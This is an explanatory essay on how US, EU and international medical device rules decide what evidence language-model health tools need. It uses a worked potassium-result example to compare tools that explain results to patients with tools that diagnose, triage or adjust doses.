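# Evidence requirements for language-model health tools: patient communication compared with diagnosis and treatment

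## How a tool's intended use decides what evidence is required

Medical device regulation governs products for diagnosing, treating, preventing or monitoring disease, from bandages and thermometers to pacemakers and software. How much proof a company must produce before selling such a product depends mostly on what the maker means people to use it for, which US law calls its intended use, and on how much harm a failure could do. In the United States, the maker of an elastic bandage registers with the regulator and starts selling, while the maker of a silicone breast implant must submit clinical data and wait for approval.

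Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, complicate this arrangement. They learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply, so one model can explain a blood test, translate a discharge letter, suggest a diagnosis or recommend a dose. An older diagnostic program did one job, and its maker could hardly describe it as anything else. The maker of a language-model product has far more freedom to say what the product is for, and therefore has some control over how much evidence is legally required. This has led to a dispute over whether a tool that only explains should need less evidence than one that diagnoses or treats.

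### One potassium result, four products

A patient taking medicine for high blood pressure might have a routine blood test that shows a potassium level of 6.1 millimoles per litre (mmol/L). Most laboratories put the top of the normal range between 5.0 and 5.5. Several common blood-pressure medicines, including ACE inhibitors, raise potassium, and a high level can disturb the heart's rhythm, sometimes fatally. The reading can also be falsely high, because blood cells that burst in the sample tube leak potassium. The result therefore needs prompt attention from someone who knows what the patient takes, how well the kidneys work and whether the sample was sound.

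A company could build four products for this situation on the same language model:

- Version A rewrites the laboratory report in plain language for the patient.
- Version B drafts a reply to the patient, which a clinician edits and sends.
- Version C tells the patient directly whether to seek emergency care.
- Version D changes the dose of the medicine.

All four versions use the same model, a file of numbers fixed during training that turns incoming text into outgoing text. They differ in the standing instructions the company writes, the records it connects, the person who reads the output first, and what the company promises its customers. Version D also needs a link to the prescribing system. An engineer who could inspect only the model could not tell which product it came from, and any gap in what the model has learned about potassium is present in every version.

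The law, however, regulates products by their intended purpose, and these versions have different purposes. For version A, a regulator has to decide whether the product is a medical device at all. For version B, the regulator has to decide how far a clinician's check changes the product's status. Versions C and D look much more like medical devices from the start, and the main question is how much evidence is enough.

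### What makes software a medical device

In the US, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in their cure, mitigation, treatment or prevention (Sarata, 2023, *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*, written for the US Congress). The list of articles does not name software, but the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), treats software with such a purpose as a device. The exceptions are five kinds of function, listed in an FDA presentation, that Congress removed from the definition in 2016.

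The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually known as the Medical Device Regulation, does name software. Its list of medical purposes is longer, adding monitoring, prediction and prognosis to diagnosis, prevention and treatment. Both definitions depend on what a product is intended for, so one program can be a medical device while another with the same code is not. Neither list mentions explaining a result to the patient, so the maker of version A can argue that its tool is not a medical device because other people measure the potassium and decide what to do about it, while the tool only puts the result into ordinary words.

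According to *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023), from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), a general-purpose model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims for it. A model probably is a device if a company develops, adapts or directs it towards medical purposes, or if its developer claims that it can serve one. On this reading, a hospital product may fall under device law even if it is built on the same underlying model as ChatGPT, which falls outside that law as a general assistant.

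### How a regulator establishes intended use

US regulators infer a product's intended use from evidence, and the company's stated purpose is only part of that evidence. Section 801.4 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. The evidence can include what those people say or write, such as labels, advertisements and spoken statements. It can also include the product's design or composition, or the circumstances in which the company distributes it.

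The FDA added the words "design or composition" in 2021. *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer Products* (2021), by the law firm Sidley, lists other evidence that can be considered: directions to the sales force, internal documents, the product's well-known uses and abuses, and even claims that the company never made in public. Suppose version A carries a notice that it does not give medical advice, but its designers have also programmed it to show a red banner and the emergency number whenever potassium passes 6.0. The notice and the banner are evidence of different purposes, and an FDA official could cite the banner to argue that the company is really selling version C.

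A company's knowledge that people use its product for a particular purpose may also show intent, even if the company neither labels nor advertises the product for that purpose. Under a narrow exception, a firm does not acquire a new intended use solely because it knows that health care providers prescribe or use its device in a new way, provided that the device already has FDA authorisation or is exempt from premarket notification. On the plain wording, this exception would not protect the maker of a general chatbot that patients consult about their blood tests, because the chatbot is neither authorised nor exempt and patients are not health care providers. The FDA would still have to persuade a court that knowing about this use amounts to intending it.

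European law determines intended use from fewer sources than the American rule does. Article 2(12) of the Medical Device Regulation defines "intended purpose" as the use for which the device is intended according to the maker's label, instructions for use, promotional or sales materials or statements, and clinical evaluation, which is the maker's own formal assessment of the clinical data. These are all things the maker writes or says. The list omits design and surrounding circumstances, which the American rule includes. Article 7 of the European Union regulation forbids text and images that may mislead users about a device's purpose, for instance by creating a false impression about diagnosis or treatment, but it is aimed mainly at claims that overstate what a device does. A company that describes version C as though it were version A understates what its device does.

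In both the US and the EU, sales statements count as evidence of a tool's intended use. If a company's representative tells a hospital that version A will keep worried patients out of the emergency department, that statement is evidence of a medical purpose.

Responsibility can also pass from a supplier to a distributor or seller. Under section 801.4, a distributor or seller that intends a device for different uses than its supplier did must provide labelling that matches those uses. In the EU, the manufacturer is whoever makes a device, or has it designed or made, and markets it under its own name or trademark. A start-up that sells version C under its own brand is therefore the manufacturer of version C, even if it licensed the model from a company that never mentioned medicine.

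### Risk classes and the three US routes to market

Once a product counts as a device, the regulator classifies it by risk. The United States has three classes. Class I covers the lowest-risk devices, such as elastic bandages, which are subject only to general controls, including registration, proper labelling and injury reporting. Class II covers moderate-risk devices and adds special controls written for each type of device, such as performance standards or a patient registry. Class III covers the highest-risk devices, which require premarket approval. Other jurisdictions divide the scale differently but also classify devices by risk.

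Intended use can also affect a device's class. The FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* gives the example of a scalpel, whose intended use is to cut tissue. If the label adds a more specialised indication, such as "for making incisions in the cornea", the class may depend on that too. Software can be labelled more narrowly in the same way. "Explains laboratory results" and "advises patients on ACE inhibitors whether a potassium result is an emergency" could describe the same program, but the second description exposes its maker to far more questions.

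A device's class largely determines its route to market. According to the FDA, 74% of class I device types need no premarket submission. Devices that do need one take one of three routes, and the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence in Software as a Medical Device* confirms that AI products use the same three.

The most common route is the 510(k), named after a section of the Act. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two devices must have the same intended use, and either the same technological characteristics or different ones that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. Typical evidence is a comparison with the predicate backed by performance tests, and the FDA asks for more as the differences grow. Some submissions include a clinical study, but the route does not automatically require one.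 Sarata reports that the FDA cleared 3,173 devices this way in 2017, or 82% of all the devices it cleared or approved that year. The share is higher among AI-enabled devices. The law firm Foley counted 692 of them in *Exploring Regulatory Hurdles*, and 668 had come through 510(k).

The second route, De Novo classification, is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk. The law automatically puts a device without a predicate into class III, whatever its risk, and De Novo lets the FDA move it down. The maker proposes a class, and for class II it also proposes special controls and explains how they would keep the device reasonably safe and effective. The evidence has to support that explanation, so it varies with the product. Once the FDA grants the request, the device becomes a predicate for later ones. Sarata's example of a De Novo device is a 23andMe genetic test that gives consumers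 information about their inherited risk of disease. It is a useful precedent for version A because it gives information directly to lay people, who may take it to their doctor or change how they live, and the FDA regulates it as a class II device with extensive controls on its labelling.

Premarket approval is the most demanding route. The FDA judges directly whether the device is reasonably safe and effective for its intended use, rather than comparing it with an older device as in a 510(k) review, and it also inspects the factory. The FDA's *Overview of Device Regulation* describes clinical data as part of the submission. The legal standard is "valid scientific evidence", which includes well-controlled investigations, partially controlled studies, well-documented case histories and reports of significant human experience with a marketed device. No general rule requires a randomised trial.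 Few AI products have taken this route. In Foley's count, 21 devices went through De Novo, which leaves three for premarket approval.

The Institute of Medicine, an advisory body to the US government, concluded in 2011 that devices on the 510(k) route, the dominant one, were not getting a thorough evaluation of safety and effectiveness. This criticism is relevant to language models because a comparison with a predicate can only be as informative as the evidence behind the predicate.

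### Kinds of evidence, from the lightest to the heaviest

The least demanding form of evidence is software verification, in which the maker checks, without involving patients, that the program meets its written specification. For version A, engineers might run thousands of reports through the tool and confirm that every rewrite keeps the figure 6.1, the unit and the laboratory's warning flag. Even this is harder with language models, because the same report can produce different wording on different runs. The MHRA also warned that a company building on someone else's model may not have the development records that the usual software standards require.

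In human factors testing, intended users try the product under realistic conditions while observers look for dangerous mistakes. A tester could show version A's explanation to people who take blood-pressure medicines and ask what they would do next. If half of them would wait for next month's appointment when they should act sooner, the explanation fails even if it is accurate.

Retrospective tests use the records of past patients. The maker runs version C on several thousand old potassium results and compares its advice with what specialists recommend or with what happened to the patients. Such a test is fairly cheap and exposes nobody to harm. But nobody acts on the output, so the test measures only the advice, not the patient's response to it.

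A prospective study follows current patients while the tool is in use, so it reveals problems such as missing medication lists and messages that nobody opens. But if every patient in the study has the tool, researchers cannot easily tell whether those patients did better than they would have under usual care. A randomised trial allows that comparison by assigning patients or clinics by chance to the tool or to usual care. It is the most expensive kind of evidence, and the expense rises steeply when the harm is a rare one, such as a cardiac arrest after a missed potassium result.

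This order ranks evidence by how hard it is to produce, which only roughly matches how valuable it is. A trial with a few hundred patients could easily miss a fault that garbles one report in five thousand, but an engineer might find it in an afternoon.

### The three-part scheme of the device regulators' forum

The best-known framework for combining these kinds of evidence comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators. Its *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)* (2017) sets out non-binding principles that each country may adopt, and divides the clinical evaluation of software into three parts.

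Valid clinical association means that the software's output is linked to the patient's condition. The maker has to show that the link is accepted in medicine or supported by good evidence. Published studies and professional guidelines are often enough, but for a new kind of link the maker may need to analyse existing data or run a trial. For analytical validation, the maker has to show that the software processes its input correctly and produces accurate, reliable and precise output. The evidence can come from verification records, curated databases or previously collected patient data. For clinical validation, the maker has to show that using the output achieves the intended purpose in the target population and in real care. The IMDRF's measures for this include sensitivity (the share of true cases that the software detects), specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly identifies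 as healthy) and clinical usability. The maker may rely on earlier studies of the same intended use, extrapolate from studies of a different use if it can justify doing so, or collect new data.

Applied to the potassium result, the scheme produces a different set of tasks for each version.

| Version | Valid clinical association | Analytical validation | Clinical validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: rewrites the report | Is the explanation of high potassium standard medical knowledge? | Does the rewrite keep the number, the unit and the warning? | Do patients understand it and respond sensibly? |
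| B: drafts a reply | Does the suggested reply follow accepted practice? | Does the draft match the patient's record, run after run? | Are the messages that clinicians finally send safe and useful? |
| C: advises on emergency care | Do the potassium level, medicines and symptoms indicate how urgent the case is? | Does the same case get the same advice, however the patient words it? | Do the right patients go to hospital, and do the others stay safe at home? |
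| D: changes the dose | Does the dosing rule rest on good evidence? | Does the tool pick the right drug and calculate the right dose? | Do potassium and blood pressure stay within safe limits? |

The IMDRF expects all three parts from any software that counts as a medical device. For version A, the whole top row therefore depends on whether the tool is first judged to be a device. The amount of evidence required then depends on how well established the clinical link is and on the risk. The IMDRF grades risk on a grid that combines the seriousness of the condition with how much weight the output carries in the decision. Independent review matters more for higher-risk tools. For the lowest-risk tools, the maker may declare its own evidence adequate where national law allows.

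The scheme predates today's language models. The IMDRF had in mind an algorithm that takes in patient data and returns a defined output, such as a risk score. A language model returns free text, and a patient who reads version A's explanation can type a follow-up question that no one tested the tool on.

The IMDRF text's official standing in the United States has also weakened. The FDA issued it as its own guidance in December 2017 and withdrew it on 7 January 2026, as the law firm Sheppard Mullin reports in *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). McCarty (2026) wrote in *CDRH withdraws guidance for clinical evaluation of SaMD* that the withdrawal appeared to fit a wider relaxation of digital health rules. The withdrawal did not change the three routes to market, which are set by statute. In the EU, European Commission guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software follows the same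 three parts.

Under the IMDRF scheme, a maker that cannot produce the evidence for one of the three parts can keep analysing data, change the software, change the clinical condition it targets, or modify the intended use to one that the available evidence supports. The last option is sound for a conventional device, since a thermometer that nobody has tested on newborns should not be labelled for newborns. With a language model, however, it takes almost no effort. A company that has no clinical data for version C can rename the product, rewrite its website and sell it as version A, and the model will still answer a frightened patient who asks whether 6.1 means they need to go to the hospital.

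## The case for asking less of tools that only communicate

Companies can exploit a rule based on intended use by relabelling their products, but the principle behind the rule is older than language models. The Global Harmonization Task Force (GHTF), a voluntary group of regulators and companies that preceded the IMDRF, set it out in *Principles of Medical Devices Classification* (2012). Under this principle, oversight should increase with a device's potential to harm a patient or user, without imposing unwarranted costs on the maker or regulator or delaying the product's release.

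Similarly, Congress has required the FDA since 1997 to take the "least burdensome" approach to premarket review. The agency defined this in *The Least Burdensome Provisions* (2019) as obtaining the minimum information that adequately answers a regulatory question, in the most efficient way and at the right time. This approach does not change the legal standard for clearance or approval.

The principle supports requiring less evidence for language-model tools that only explain, translate or draft than for those that diagnose or treat. Some reasons for this position are stronger than others.

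### Reasons for a lighter test

An error in written text usually causes harm only if someone believes it. If version A calls a potassium of 6.1 normal, the patient's doctor still has the laboratory's own report. If version B makes the same mistake, the clinician can correct the draft before sending it. Version D, however, changes the dose whether or not anyone has read its reasoning. The protection in versions A and B depends on the reader's ability to spot the mistake. Clinicians often can, though experiments are needed to establish how reliably. A patient who asked for an explanation because the report made no sense to them is much less likely to notice the error.

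The harm from a communication error is also often smaller and easier to undo. Someone who reads a muddled explanation of a slightly raised cholesterol result may worry for a week, and the doctor can correct the misunderstanding at the next appointment. A wrong dose of a blood thinner can cause a bleed before then. But some communication errors are urgent too, because a patient who misunderstands a potassium result of 6.1 mmol/L may need treatment before anyone notices the mistake.

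Supporters of lighter rules also compare these tools with what the patient would otherwise have, which is often an unread leaflet or a reply that arrives days late. Radiologists write mainly for other clinicians, yet patients increasingly open the reports through online portals, according to *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*. In a randomised trial, *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, researchers prompted an AI system to simplify a brain scan report, using a question that real patients ask. Patients understood the simplified version significantly better than the radiologist's original.

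The wider evidence is large but lopsided. The review *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* covers 38 studies and 12,922 simplified reports, but only 387 lay people helped judge them, and 35 of the studies used OpenAI's GPT models. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* reports two online experiments in which simpler explanations of treatments for insomnia and nicotine dependence raised people's perceived understanding, but the experiments did not test what people knew. A fluent but wrong explanation might also raise that score. A leaflet has the advantage that someone can check it once and every patient then gets the same text.

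Trials cost money and take time, and patients who would have benefited go without the tool while they run. Innolitics, a consultancy that takes AI devices through FDA review, argued in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) that a premarket study tests one model version on one population, months before launch, and that the developer must pay for it before earning any revenue. Innolitics has a commercial interest in cheaper reviews, and its argument applies equally to diagnostic and communication tools. It supports asking less of communication tools in particular only if their errors do so little damage that the expense and delay of a trial would outweigh the harm it could prevent.

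Regulators also have limited staff. In January 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, told Fox Business that software "simply providing information" could go without FDA regulation. He said of ChatGPT and Google that "we're not going to outrun that lion", as *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation* reports. He made an exception for products that claim medical-grade accuracy, because he did not want people changing their medicines based on an estimate. If the FDA reviewed every tool that explains a blood test, it would have fewer people to examine products like version D. Limited staff is a good reason to set priorities, but it doesn't affect whether a particular tool is safe.

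### The IMDRF risk grid

*Software as a Medical Device* (IMDRF, 2014) applies proportionality through a grid with two dimensions, the patient's state of health and the role the software's information plays in decisions about care. The IMDRF published its scheme for clinical evaluation three years later.

There are three states of health:

- **Critical:** accurate or timely diagnosis or treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline. The patient may be fragile or need major treatment.
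- **Serious:** accuracy matters for avoiding unnecessary procedures such as biopsies, or timely treatment matters for preventing lasting damage. The disease progresses moderately and is often curable, and treatment is not normally urgent enough to decide between life and death.
- **Non-serious:** the condition changes slowly and predictably, and patients need only minor treatment.

The information also has three possible roles. Software "treats or diagnoses" if someone will use its output for immediate or near-term action, such as delivering therapy or detecting a disease. It "drives clinical management" if it guides the next test or treatment, such as by sorting patients by urgency or helping a doctor reach a diagnosis. It "informs clinical management" if it sets out options or gathers clinical information but doesn't trigger immediate or near-term action.

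| Patient's state | Output informs | Output drives | Output treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

The IMDRF's category IV covers software with the greatest potential impact on the patient or the public, such as software that analyses brain images to choose a treatment for acute stroke. Category I includes software that stores old blood-pressure readings for a clinician to review later. These categories are not legal device classes, and the IMDRF left each country to decide what controls should follow from them.

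A potassium of 6.1 belongs in the critical row, because prompt treatment may prevent a fatal heart rhythm. The four versions then fall as follows:

| Version | Role of the information | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A: rewrites the report | Informs, if the tool counts as a medical device | II, or outside the grid |
| B: drafts a reply | Informs if the draft only explains; drives if it proposes a next step | II or III, or outside the grid if it only explains |
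| C: advises on emergency care | Drives, because the IMDRF lists triage under this role | III |
| D: changes the dose | Treats | IV |

Version A may fall outside the grid because the grid covers only software with a medical purpose. The IMDRF excludes software for "clinical communication and workflow", such as patient registration, appointment scheduling, and voice and video calls. The maker of version A could argue that explaining a result is communication too. The comparison is imperfect because a video call carries the doctor's own words to the patient, while version A generates new ones. If a regulator rejects the argument, version A goes into category II.

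If a product's stated use covers several situations, the IMDRF applies the highest category among them. A tool that explains any laboratory report would therefore be above category I, even if most blood results are harmless. A tool limited to minor results in healthy adults would be in category I.

The 2014 text also treats a serious situation as critical when lay people use the software without support from specialists. This moves a tool that informs from category I to category II. The IMDRF does not apply the rule consistently in its own examples. It puts a calculator that gives diabetic patients their insulin dose in category II, although a patient using it alone at home would seem to bring it into category III. So a plain-language explanation of a dangerous potassium result falls in the same category as the insulin calculator.

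The grid therefore supports a lighter test for communication tools, which fall two categories lower in the critical and serious rows, but it gives much less support for exempting them.

### What the IMDRF added in 2025

In January 2025 the forum supplemented the grid with *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (N81). The document keeps the four categories and assigns none of its own. It covers software inside physical devices as well as standalone software, and it describes a product in much more detail: who uses it and where, when in care its output arrives, how independently it acts, how far the user can follow its reasoning, and how the software changes over time.

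The IMDRF's guidance partly helps the maker of version A. It treats two otherwise identical products as distinct devices if their makers intend them for different contexts, so sharing a model with version D does not by itself give version A the same risk. But N81 counts indirect harm, including the loss of effectiveness when information is inadequate, incorrect or missing. A rewrite that leaves out the laboratory's warning flag could therefore count as harmful even if every remaining sentence is true.

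N81 also suggests setting the probability of software failure at 1 when estimating risk, because experts have no agreed way to calculate it. A maker following this advice would assume that version A will sometimes misstate the potassium result and then ask what the patient is likely to do. Claims of high accuracy would not lower the estimate at that stage.

One of the document's examples is close to version A. Software collects readings from a heart failure patient's wearable monitor and displays the trends, either to the patient alone or to a clinician as well. The IMDRF suggests that when a clinician sees them, the clinician's training may make some hazards less likely, and the patient no longer has to work out alone when to contact a doctor. But the information then has to suit both readers, and the IMDRF warns that adding a trained user does not always reduce risk.

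RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the final text also has a new reminder to revisit the risk assessment as software changes. A company that licenses its model may need to do this even if it has changed nothing itself, because the supplier can update the model.

### The Chamber of Commerce on tools for patients

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that grades tools by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA also asked whether tools for patients carry greater risk because patients may be less able to judge the output, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

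The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) is a business federation whose members include device makers and suppliers of foundation models (general-purpose models on which other companies build products). In its 19 October response, it urged the FDA not to presume that a tool is riskier just because patients use it. The Chamber contrasted a tool that raises information to discuss at a future visit with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. It wanted the FDA to consider how a tool's output leads to clinical action, including how urgent the case is and whether a qualified person reviews the output first.

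This argument is better than one for exempting all explanations, and it reveals a weakness in the IMDRF's lay-user rule, which moves a serious situation up a row regardless of how long the patient has to act. It gives less support to version A in the potassium case. A patient who reads a reassuring explanation may wait to raise the result at an appointment three weeks away, a delay that is dangerous by the Chamber's own test of urgency.

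The Chamber also argued that requirements should rise gradually with risk. If a small difference in how a company describes its product greatly increases its regulatory burden, the company has an incentive to design around the boundary. The boundary between devices and non-devices creates the same incentive, but the Chamber still wants the FDA to determine whether each function meets the statutory definition of a device before grading its risk. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not specify which functions count as devices.

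### A calculation of expected harm

Proportionality depends on how much harm a tool is likely to do, and a simple formula gives a rough estimate:

**expected harm = messages sent × error rate × chance of reliance × severity**

The first two terms give the number of wrong messages. The chance of reliance is the share of those messages that somebody acts on, and severity is the average harm when somebody does. The formula extends the usual definition of risk in device engineering, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* finds the same two elements in the FDA's 2026 proposal.

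The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic. Severity is measured in days of healthy life lost, and for version D a "message" means a dose change.

| Illustrative figures | Version A | Version D |
|---|---|---|
| Messages a year | 10,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Error rate | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of reliance | 5% | 90% |
| Severity | 0.5 days | 10 days |
| Expected harm per message | 0.00025 days | 0.09 days |
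| Expected harm a year | 2,500 days | 1,800 days |

Supporters of a lighter test have in mind that each output from version D is 360 times as harmful as one from version A. But version A sends 500 times as many, so it does more harm in total. With these figures, version A's total harm exceeds version D's once it sends more than 7.2 million messages a year. The IMDRF noted in 2014 that software can spread in many copies beyond its maker's control, but the IMDRF's grid does not include how many people use a product.

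The cost of a study is also a weaker objection when a tool is used at high volume. In the first year, a $2 million study would add $100 to the cost of each of version D's dose changes, but only 20 cents to each of version A's messages.

The argument about delay is stronger, because volume multiplies the benefits too. Suppose that each message from version A gives its reader a thousandth of a day of healthy life, about a minute and a half, before subtracting any harm. The tool then provides 10,000 days of benefit and causes 2,500 days of harm a year, for a net gain of 7,500 days. If a trial delayed the launch by a year and led to improvements that halved the error rate, it would prevent 1,250 days of harm a year and take six years to make up for the delay. The company would probably have replaced the model long before then. If a month of laboratory testing led to the same improvement, it would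 make up for its delay in six months.

On these assumptions, version A should face a short test before sale, and a long trial would do more harm than good. This conclusion depends heavily on the severity figure, which is an average. Version A's 2,500 days of harm could mean that 5,000 people each lose half a day, or that one person dies about seven years early and the other 4,999 are unharmed. A random sample of laboratory reports would probably contain very few results as dangerous as a potassium of 6.1, so the maker would have to add such cases to the test deliberately.

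## How United States law separates communication from diagnosis and treatment

An American company planning to sell version A would start with section 520(o)(1) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, not with an estimate of expected harm. Congress added the section through the 21st Century Cures Act in December 2016. It lists five kinds of software function that are not medical devices. The maker of a function on the list does not have to give the FDA any evidence before selling it, regardless of how many people use it.

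The exclusions apply to functions rather than whole products, so one part of an app can be a medical device while the rest is not. None of them is specifically for communication with patients. To be exempt, a tool that explains results has to fit an exclusion that Congress wrote for another purpose.

### Offices, wellness, records and results

The FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) reproduces the first four exclusions and gives the agency's reading of them. They cover software for:

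- administrative support of a health care facility, such as billing, appointment schedules and laboratory workflow;
- maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle, if the function has nothing to do with diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease;
- electronic patient records that do the job of a paper chart, if health professionals or people they supervise created, stored, transferred or reviewed the records and the system holds a federal certification;
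- transferring, storing, converting or displaying laboratory results and other device data, along with a professional's findings, general information about those findings and general background on the test.

A chatbot that books appointments clearly fits the administrative exclusion. The lifestyle exclusion does not cover version A, because its readers take medicine for high blood pressure. The records and results exclusions seem more likely to apply, but a function loses the records exclusion if its maker intends it to interpret or analyse records for diagnosis or treatment, and the results exclusion if its maker intends it to interpret or analyse results.

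Congress also allowed the FDA to bring an excluded function, including one in a communication tool, back under device law. The agency must first give notice, allow time for comment, and issue an order finding that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### Displaying a result or interpreting it

Of the exclusions, the one for results is the most likely to cover Version A. In the FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, an online questionnaire for developers, the maker must answer whether the software is "solely" for transferring, storing, converting or displaying data, and later whether it analyses or interprets the data. A maker that cannot answer yes to the first question and no to the second has to move on to the rules for decision support.

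Version A could write any of these sentences from the same laboratory report:

- "Your potassium was 6.1 mmol/L."
- "Potassium is a mineral that helps to control your heartbeat."
- "The laboratory marked this result as high."
- "This level could be dangerous with the medicine you take."

The sentence giving the number displays a result, and the sentence about the heartbeat gives general background. The sentence about the laboratory's mark probably qualifies too, because the laboratory compared the number with the normal range and version A only repeats that comparison. The warning about the medicine is an interpretation.

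The FDA interprets the exclusion as covering little more than plain display. Under its 2019 guidance, software that analyses device data to flag an out-of-range value does not qualify. If the laboratory sends only the number and version A adds the word "high", version A arguably does the same. A red banner that appears whenever potassium passes 6.0 would be a clearer case.

Calling the rewrite a format conversion does not help much either. The FDA defines conversion as following a preset specification, and gives the example of software that turns data from a pulse oximeter, a clip that measures blood oxygen, into a printable file. A language model has no preset specification for its wording or for what it leaves out.

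The maker of a tool that simplifies radiology reports has a better argument, because a radiologist has already interpreted the image and the statute expressly covers findings by a health professional. Rephrasing "no acute fracture" as "no new broken bone" is close to display, but adding that the pain will therefore settle by itself goes well beyond it.

FDLI's *21st Century Cures Act Provides (Some) Clarity on FDA’s Regulation of Software* (2017) pointed out that, in the decision-support exclusion, Congress used "analyze" both for something software must not do and for something it may do. The FDA has since resolved this ambiguity by looking at what the software analyzes, but it has not said how much software can reword a displayed result before the result counts as interpreted.

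Version A does not automatically become a device if it loses the exclusion, because a device must also have a medical purpose. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) lists general patient education among the functions that are not devices, even when the software selects information to suit the patient. Its examples include portals through which professionals send patients material about their condition, and tools that help patients ask their doctor appropriate questions. The list also includes translations of medical terms.

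A cautious company could design version A around those examples. The tool would repeat the number and the laboratory's mark, give some background on potassium and suggest questions for the doctor. But it must not perform any clinical assessment, so it could not tell patients whether 6.1 is dangerous for them, which most would want to know.

### The four criteria for decision support

The fifth exclusion covers software that makes recommendations about care. The FDA explains it in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version dated 6 January. A function falls outside device law only if it meets all four criteria:

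1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a monitoring system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, instead of relying primarily on the software.

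The guidance uses potassium to show how the first two criteria work together. Software that converts a laboratory instrument's electrical response into a potassium level analyses a signal, so it is a device. Once the level is in the patient's record, it counts as medical information, which decision-support software may analyse.

Repeated measurements are harder to classify. The FDA treats both continuous glucose monitor readings and a series of tests over 24 hours for troponin, a marker of heart damage, as patterns. Yet its list of non-device functions includes software that interprets a hospital patient's daily basic metabolic panel, a routine blood test that includes potassium, and suggests several options for intravenous fluids. The agency acknowledges a continuum between single and continuous samples. A tool that tracks potassium once a day probably counts as non-device software, but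 one that tracks it every two hours may not.

Software can meet the third criterion if it offers a list of options, even a ranked one, but not if it gives the professional a specific diagnosis or instructions.

The fourth criterion comes closest to requiring evidence. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling describe in plain language how the maker developed and validated the algorithm, what data it used, and what the clinical studies found. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data for the professional. In one of the FDA's examples, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It is still a device because the maker does not adequately disclose the inputs, the independence of the validation data, or the variables that drove each recommendation.

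This is difficult for a company that licenses a foundation model, since it may not know what data the model was trained on. It could have the tool show the guideline and patient data behind each suggestion, and run and publish its own validation study. Makers of non-device decision support therefore need some evidence to show clinicians, even though the FDA does not review that evidence before sale.

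Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions also fails the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, which grows when people must act quickly. For example, software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin is not a device, but software that estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and indicates treatment with the antidote is a device, because it gives a specific directive in an emergency.

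### Why recommendations to patients do not qualify

Congress limited the decision-support exclusion to software for health care professionals. The FDA reads that term to include doctors, nurses, pharmacists and other licensed practitioners, but not patients or caregivers. In its view, software that supports or gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

The fourth criterion suggests this may be because a patient can read the cited guideline without being able to judge whether it applies. A licence is a crude measure of that ability, since a patient with long-standing kidney disease may know more about potassium than a newly qualified physical therapist. But a company can tell in advance who holds a licence.

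The legal status of a sentence can depend on who sees it. For example, "Consider repeating the potassium test or reviewing the ACE inhibitor" may be non-device decision support when shown to a nurse but a device output when shown to the patient.

The FDA's earlier draft guidance was more explicit about patient tools than the final 2022 version. Cooley's *FDA's Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023) describes a table in the draft showing that decision support for patients and caregivers did not qualify for the exclusion but was subject to enforcement discretion. The final guidance dropped the table and referred readers to the agency's separate policies on low-risk software.

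The 2026 guidance takes the same approach. Its list of policies for patient tools includes the IMDRF's scheme for clinical evaluation, which the FDA had withdrawn as its own guidance three weeks earlier. Makers of patient tools may reasonably be unsure how much weight to give the scheme.

### What changed between 2022 and 2026

Software that gives a professional one answer instead of a list still fails the third criterion, so it is still legally a device. The main change is that the FDA now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, meaning it will not enforce the device requirements, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion.

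The examples in the guidance cover much of ordinary medicine. Software may recommend a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotic use. It may estimate a patient's risk of a future heart attack or stroke, but not the risk in the next 24 hours. It may recommend a particular course of care for a patient with chronic low back pain, but not for one whose back pain follows an injury.

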